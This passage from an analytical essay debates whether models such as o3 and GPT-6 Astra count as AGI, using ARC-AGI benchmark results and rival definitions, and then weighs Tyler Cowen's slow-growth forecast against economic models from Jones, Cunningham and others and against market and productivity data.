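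Another of Mollick's readers thought that o3's failure to meet OpenAI's definition was "a statement of fact" and not a matter of debate. Mollick replied that OpenAI's definition set a very high bar compared with others, and that the AI of the day was good enough to have a serious impact even if it never improved. A third reader answered that the locomotive had a real impact too. This seems right as an objection to using the term AGI, since many narrow inventions have changed how people work. But o3 had a much wider range than a locomotive, and Mollick did mention that it could do many intellectual tasks it had not been specifically trained for. The term "jagged AGI" describes o3 well, but it doesn't settle whether a jagged system is general enough to count as AGI.

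### Give up the term, or say that AGI is already here?

Milan Griffes and Andrew Conner concluded from the same jaggedness that the term "AGI" is useless, in correspondence that Griffes published on the Effective Altruism Forum after Cowen's post. Griffes thought the term could not be well specified while AI was superhuman at many things and far below human level at many others. He also noticed that people now routinely say this and then discuss when AGI will arrive, much as they say that an Ivy League degree doesn't track quality but are still impressed by one.

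Conner compares AGI to an "artificial general machine" that somebody in the 19th century might have looked forward to. Machines became far better than people at digging holes and bending metal, about as good at washing dishes, and barely able to sew clothes. Nobody can name the year machines overtook humans at mechanical tasks, and Conner considers the question meaningless. He thinks it is meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and that people should plan for this, but he expects the boundary to stay so fuzzy that we may not notice the day it becomes true.

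That last concession weakens the case for dropping the term, because "better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks" is itself a demanding definition of AGI. Vague words can also have clear cases. A three-year-old isn't an adult, even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes one. A commenter on Griffes's post argued similarly about o3 that human-level performance on a test like ARC-AGI-2 is necessary for AGI, though far from sufficient, so a model that fails it can't qualify.

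*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, gives a more practical reason to avoid the word. It recommends watching for sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, because a system could have these dangerous abilities and still not count as AGI if it can't fold clothes or drive a car. For a government deciding what to regulate, this is surely better than arguing about a label. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, led the attempt to define AGI precisely seven months later.

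In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that the question is settled in favour of AI. They assume that humans have general intelligence and ask what a fair comparison with them would require. Human intelligence comes in degrees, so they see no reason to expect perfection from AI. They compare sceptics to people who defend a theory by retreating each time it fails. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

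One objection to Chen and colleagues is that they judge people and language models alike by their outputs, even though engineers know what they trained the models to do and nobody designed the human mind. But most of the definitions above are also based only on what a system can do, and Morris and colleagues make this an explicit principle. The phrase "reasonable standards" is a bigger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues also had a reasonable standard, and four months earlier the best model they scored got 57%. The two groups disagree more about whether a system with large gaps in its abilities can be generally intelligent than about the machines themselves. Chen and colleagues were also writing about the AI of early 2026, so they could be right even if Cowen's claim about o3 was premature.

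### The same argument about GPT-6 Astra

Newer models have scored far higher than o3 on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 42.4% in August, about fourteen times o3's score. If o3 wasn't AGI because it failed ARC-AGI-2, that reason doesn't apply to the top-scoring models.

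At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman closed OpenAI's press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Siegler took as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in the announcement, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

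Huang did not say what he meant by AGI, though in March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that this remained "a hypothetical" for Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus had made a similar complaint about Cowen, although Cowen, unlike Huang, had nothing to sell.

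Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped write a definition set at the level of an ordinary educated adult. If so, Marcus has run into Mollick's dilemma, because a list of feats few humans could manage tests for something beyond human-level AI.

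The AGI Society, which runs the main AGI research conference, tried to settle the matter in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by checking Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a threshold, and that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For some older tests, such as Turing's imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model did the company's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra formalized and verified the result.

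Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. Four months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported scores below 1% for both models. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories so that it could keep using them.

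It isn't obvious which score is fairer. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, which is a reason to prefer the higher score. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which are the same for every company's model. Davidad's remark about o3 as a scaffold raised the same problem, since people are still unsure how much of the surrounding software to count as part of the AI.

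With the more generous setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from machines, and its definition of AGI requires it. It still declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize had said before any model came close that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's results. Its benchmarks can therefore only show that a model isn't AGI.

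In November 2026, Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, still thought that even what he calls "Minimal AGI" was yet to come, so by his standard neither o3 nor Astra had reached it.

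## Whether AGI would transform the economy quickly

Cowen's growth forecast does not depend on his claim that o3 is AGI. He made the forecast at a conference in 2024, before OpenAI had previewed o3, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not bring growth of 20% a year or more. Cowen said he strongly believed that AIs would be smart and conscientious, and that they would add "something like half a percentage point a year" to growth. He repeated the number in his February 2025 essay on slow take-off and called it "very much a guess".

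An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years and 22% larger after 40. Cowen told Patel that over such a period the difference would "transform the entire world", although people would hardly notice it in any one year. His claim seems too strong if the change is measured in output. An economy growing at 2% gets 22% larger in ten years, so after 40 years with Cowen's half-point boost from AI, Americans would be about as rich as they would otherwise have been after 50. He may have been thinking of benefits that GDP measures badly, since his example was a drug that arrives after 10 years instead of 20.

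### Cowen's reasons

Cowen starts from the cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up more and more of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. He told Patel that government is about 18% of the US economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6% or 7%, and that with nonprofits this comes to half. He expects these sectors to use AI badly, and thinks it would take perhaps 30 years for something better to replace them. (Half is probably too high, because the categories overlap. Government pays for most American schools, for instance, and many hospitals are nonprofits.)

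Cowen also expects other inputs to become bottlenecks as intelligence gets cheap. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve the drugs. Energy could run short, employees might refuse to use AI, and parents might resist changes to the world they had prepared their children for. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* quoted him in July 2025 as saying that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

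The O-ring model is a more extreme version of this, in which the weakest contributor largely determines the quality of the whole. Cowen gives the example of basketball, where opponents can keep shooting over a team's worst defender no matter how good the other four are. He thinks humans will soon be the weakest members of any team that includes AI, however much the AI improves.

Finally, Cowen points out that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but he thinks the people who build it are "basically totally wrong" about how quickly others will adopt it. His rule is to trust AI researchers about AI and people who study diffusion about diffusion. One weakness of this rule is that the diffusion experts learned from technologies, such as the dynamo, that could not help anyone adopt them, while a sufficiently capable AI might help by redesigning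 a factory around itself.

### How much a slow half can hold back

An example shows how much of the forecast the slow sectors can explain. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, people need the two outputs in fixed proportions, and workers can move freely between the sectors. One unit of combined output takes half a unit of labour from each sector. If AI makes one sector ten times as productive, that sector needs only 0.05 units of labour, while the other still needs 0.5. The total falls to 0.55, so the same workforce produces 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as much. Even if the fast sector needed no labour, output would only double.

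After the tenfold improvement, 91% of workers would be in the slow sector, which is the cost disease in an extreme form. The limit is severe, but it still allows much more growth than Cowen predicts. Spread over 30 years, a 1.8-fold rise adds about 2 percentage points a year, four times his figure. To get half a point, AI would have to make the fast sector only about 38% more productive over the whole 30 years. A stagnant half of the economy is therefore not enough to produce Cowen's number. The other half would have to adopt AI slowly too, or workers would have to get stuck where they are. (If nobody could leave the fast sector, total output would not rise at all.)

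In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes similar calculations for what he calls weak links. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output only modestly, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over 30 years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, so Cowen's figure is at least possible if the remaining tasks are essential enough.

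Jones also supports Cowen's observation that US growth rarely strays far from 2% for long. Computers have become roughly 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s, yet the long-run growth rate has not changed. But Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of the article, that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. He has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

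### Patel's extra workers and Mowshowitz's "lump of intelligence"

Patel objected that the cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers' wages rise because a barber could have done something more productive, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the workers. In the two-sector example, this would make the slow half productive too, and the twofold limit would disappear. Cowen replied that the cost disease was only one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes abundant, additional units of it are worth less and the other inputs matter more.

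Patel then asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled. Cowen was not sure that growth would noticeably change. He accepted that a world with a tenth of today's population could not sustain today's economy, but said the cases differ because shrinking an organization can destroy it, while expanding it need not help in proportion. That may be true of companies, but it is harder to believe of the world economy. Doubling the number of workers could greatly increase output without permanently raising its growth rate. AI workers, however, could keep doubling in number every year, and the series of one-off gains would look like rapid growth.

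Cowen had cited Jones as an expert who did not predict very rapid growth. Patel pointed out that population is the main input in Jones's model, so a large enough increase in AI workers would produce explosive growth. Cowen answered that the model was "far too much a one-factor model". He was entitled to reject the model, but he still relied on Jones's forecast while discarding an important part of the reasoning behind it.

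Patel's best historical example was China, which grew by around 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per person, and that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5%. China could copy machines and methods that already worked elsewhere, which a country at the technological frontier can't do. But its growth shows that a very large society can reorganize itself quickly when it has something to adopt, which counts against the more general claim that institutions always hold growth to a few percent a year.

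Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The charge is unfair if taken literally, because Cowen said that extra intelligence would be worth less and less, which does not require fixed demand. The example above supports him, since going from a tenfold improvement to an infinite one adds only 10% to total output. But this holds only as long as intelligence can't improve the slow sector. If AI can design cheaper power stations, run better clinical trials or show a hospital how to reorganize, the other inputs stop being fixed. Mowshowitz was also right that an energy bottleneck is plausible and implies considerable growth, since AI would have to expand a great deal before energy became its main constraint.

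### AI that could replace any worker

Cowen holds both that o3 is AGI and that AGI will raise growth slowly. Slow growth after o3 would not show that growth would also be slow after AGI in the sense of a machine that can do every job. o3 could answer questions very well, but it could not work as a nurse or an electrician.

Cowen does not make this mistake outright, because he made his forecast before o3 and applied it to much stronger AI. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the forecast made sense only in what he called an "AI Fizzle" world, where AI never gets far beyond its current abilities. Cowen denied that any of his views rested on pessimism about AI models, and said his optimism matched a weighted average of what people in the field told him. Both can be partly right, because Cowen may sincerely expect very capable AI and still use premises that hold only for weaker systems.

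In April 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, tried to separate the two cases. He defined AGI as being able to do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and treated it as additional labour. He assumed that there would be 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, roughly the number of powerful AI chips he expected the world to have in 2030, and that their number would double every year. Using a standard model where labour earns two-thirds of income, he calculated that GDP would rise by a third each year before any new capital. The correct figure is 59%, because doubling labour in this model multiplies output by 2 to the power of two-thirds. As investment catches up, output comes close to doubling every year.

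He then allowed for slow adoption by supposing that actual output closes about 3.5% of its gap with potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. With potential output doubling annually, growth would be only about 3% in the first year, but by the fifth year the economy would be nearly three times its original size. An ordinary adoption lag therefore delays an explosion by a few years but does not prevent it. The weak assumption is that society absorbs a constant share of the gap however wide it gets. If hospitals and courts can change only so much in a year, a bigger gap would mean more unused potential.

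Cunningham named Cowen among the people who seem to believe the world could have AGI without drastic change, but wasn't sure how much of the disagreement was about the definition. Much of it probably is, because some of Cowen's reasons depend on what AI can't do.

| Cowen's reason for slow growth | Does it hold if AI can do any job? |
|---|---|
| Government, healthcare and education adopt slowly | Partly: new providers could bypass them where the law allows |
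| Humans are the weak link in a team with AI | Only where a human has to be on the team |
| A higher IQ adds little to a person's wages | It does not answer the case for more workers |
| Energy, approvals and public opposition | Yes, and opposition might well be stronger |

Cowen's case is still plausible because of the last row. Cunningham replied that if AI were this powerful, people would have enormous incentives to get round regulations. That is true, but voters who had just lost their jobs would also have strong incentives to push for tighter ones.

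Other economists go further than Cunningham, at least about the long run. Restrepo (2025) shows that if computers can do all economically valuable work, the economy eventually automates every task that growth depends on. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. His model describes where the economy ends up, but doesn't imply that it gets there in ten years.

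In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, but think too many conditions would have to hold at once. For example, automation would have to be fast across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on what it makes cheap. They regard annual growth of 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They reject double-digit growth even though they call AI's capabilities explosive. But their baseline still adds at least four times as much to growth as Cowen's half a percentage point.

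### Is there a threshold at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree with Cowen that declaring AGI would change little. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written after o3's release, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which had an immediate effect. They expect AGI to have neither property, because companies must still build products, train staff and reorganize before a capability is worth much. They think people can only judge afterwards whether a system had the effects associated with AGI.

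Narayanan and Kapoor can also use this to explain the dispute over o3. Making AI useful takes separate work in each field, so people who judge it by different fields disagree about how much work is left. AI is close to producing a well-referenced essay on Burliuk but further from working as a travel agent. Cowen expects AI to transform the world eventually, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that uncertain. They also expect humans to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, which would be impossible if no such tasks remained.

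In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an October 2026 essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that thresholds do matter, and that how well AI agents work together matters as well as how skilled each one is. Imas, who directs DeepMind's work on the economics of AGI, says they define each threshold by how it transforms the economy. That definition fits the coordination threshold better than minimal AGI, which in their model means matching the average human working alone.

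In the model set out in the accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence*, larger firms can divide work more finely but lose more time and information to coordination. With the coordination score of 0.75 that the paper uses for most of its human workers, output per worker peaks in a firm of six. The ideal size grows as the score approaches 1 and has no limit above 1, so a single giant AI firm can take over a large market.

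In the paper's example, the economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When AI reaches minimal AGI, all fourteen keep their jobs, because coders and writers make up for each other's weaknesses in a way that copies of one model can't. But their wages fall, from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. In another version, where people can earn more outside these firms, employment changes little as AI's coordination score steadily rises, until the score reaches about 0.85. All twelve coders and writers then lose their jobs at once, as firms made up only of AI undercut the human ones.

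Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and say they are not forecasts. The model compares one state of the economy with another and doesn't show how long the change takes. It does show how employment could stay the same when AGI arrives, as Cowen would expect, but change after the next improvement. Current AI teams are far from that point. In tests the paper cites, they failed on 41% to 87% of tasks.

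### What the markets say

Cowen also told Patel that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal". If investors expected to be much richer in the future, they would have less reason to save today, and interest rates would rise. Rates should also rise if investors feared that AI would kill everyone, because they would have little reason to save for a future they did not expect to see. Normal rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome.

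Mowshowitz denies that markets are efficient enough for this to settle anything. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, offers some support. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to name investments that follow from their views. Yglesias recalls that such people mostly gave him optimistic advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, and that it paid off well. So the market seems to have underestimated AI, although a boom in chips is much smaller than explosive growth across the whole economy.

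Cowen's narrower prediction, that prices would not react much to o3, is nearly impossible to check on the day of the model's release, 16 April, because its effect can't be separated from that of other news. Nvidia had just announced that new US export restrictions would cost it up to $5.5 billion, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that day that tariffs could raise inflation and slow growth. The Nasdaq index fell about 3%.

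Averaging over many releases works better. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. This is evidence that investors respond to new models, but a simple story about faster growth predicts that yields would rise.

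In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, a typical release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome, good or bad, slightly less likely. They also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. For example, AI's gains might go mostly to rich people who save a lot, which would push up the price of safe bonds. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so bond markets support Cowen less than he suggested, but they don't support explosive growth either.

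### The economy since o3

Official data had shown little sign of a transformation by mid-2026. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that financial markets responded strongly to news about AI, but that output and employment figures did not yet show broad change. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small. US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI could have been responsible. Spending on data centres had soared, which makes GDP harder to use as a test, because building them adds to output whether or not anyone uses AI productively.

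Firms' reports fit Cowen's account of slow adoption. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Carollo and colleagues likewise found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. But almost everyone in this debate could have predicted these results. Cunningham's adoption lag would also produce an unremarkable first year, and that year begins only when AI can do every job. A boost of half a percentage point would also be hard to detect in a year or two of data, because growth varies so much anyway.

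Cowen gave the same forecast in a keynote on 21 May 2026. According to the video description in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he again blamed human bottlenecks and expected AI to change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. Mowshowitz had guessed that the progress of late 2024, including the preview of o3, would lead Cowen to raise his estimate a little, but it had not changed. One would expect this if intelligence isn't the scarce input, though a round number that began as a guess might have stayed the same anyway.
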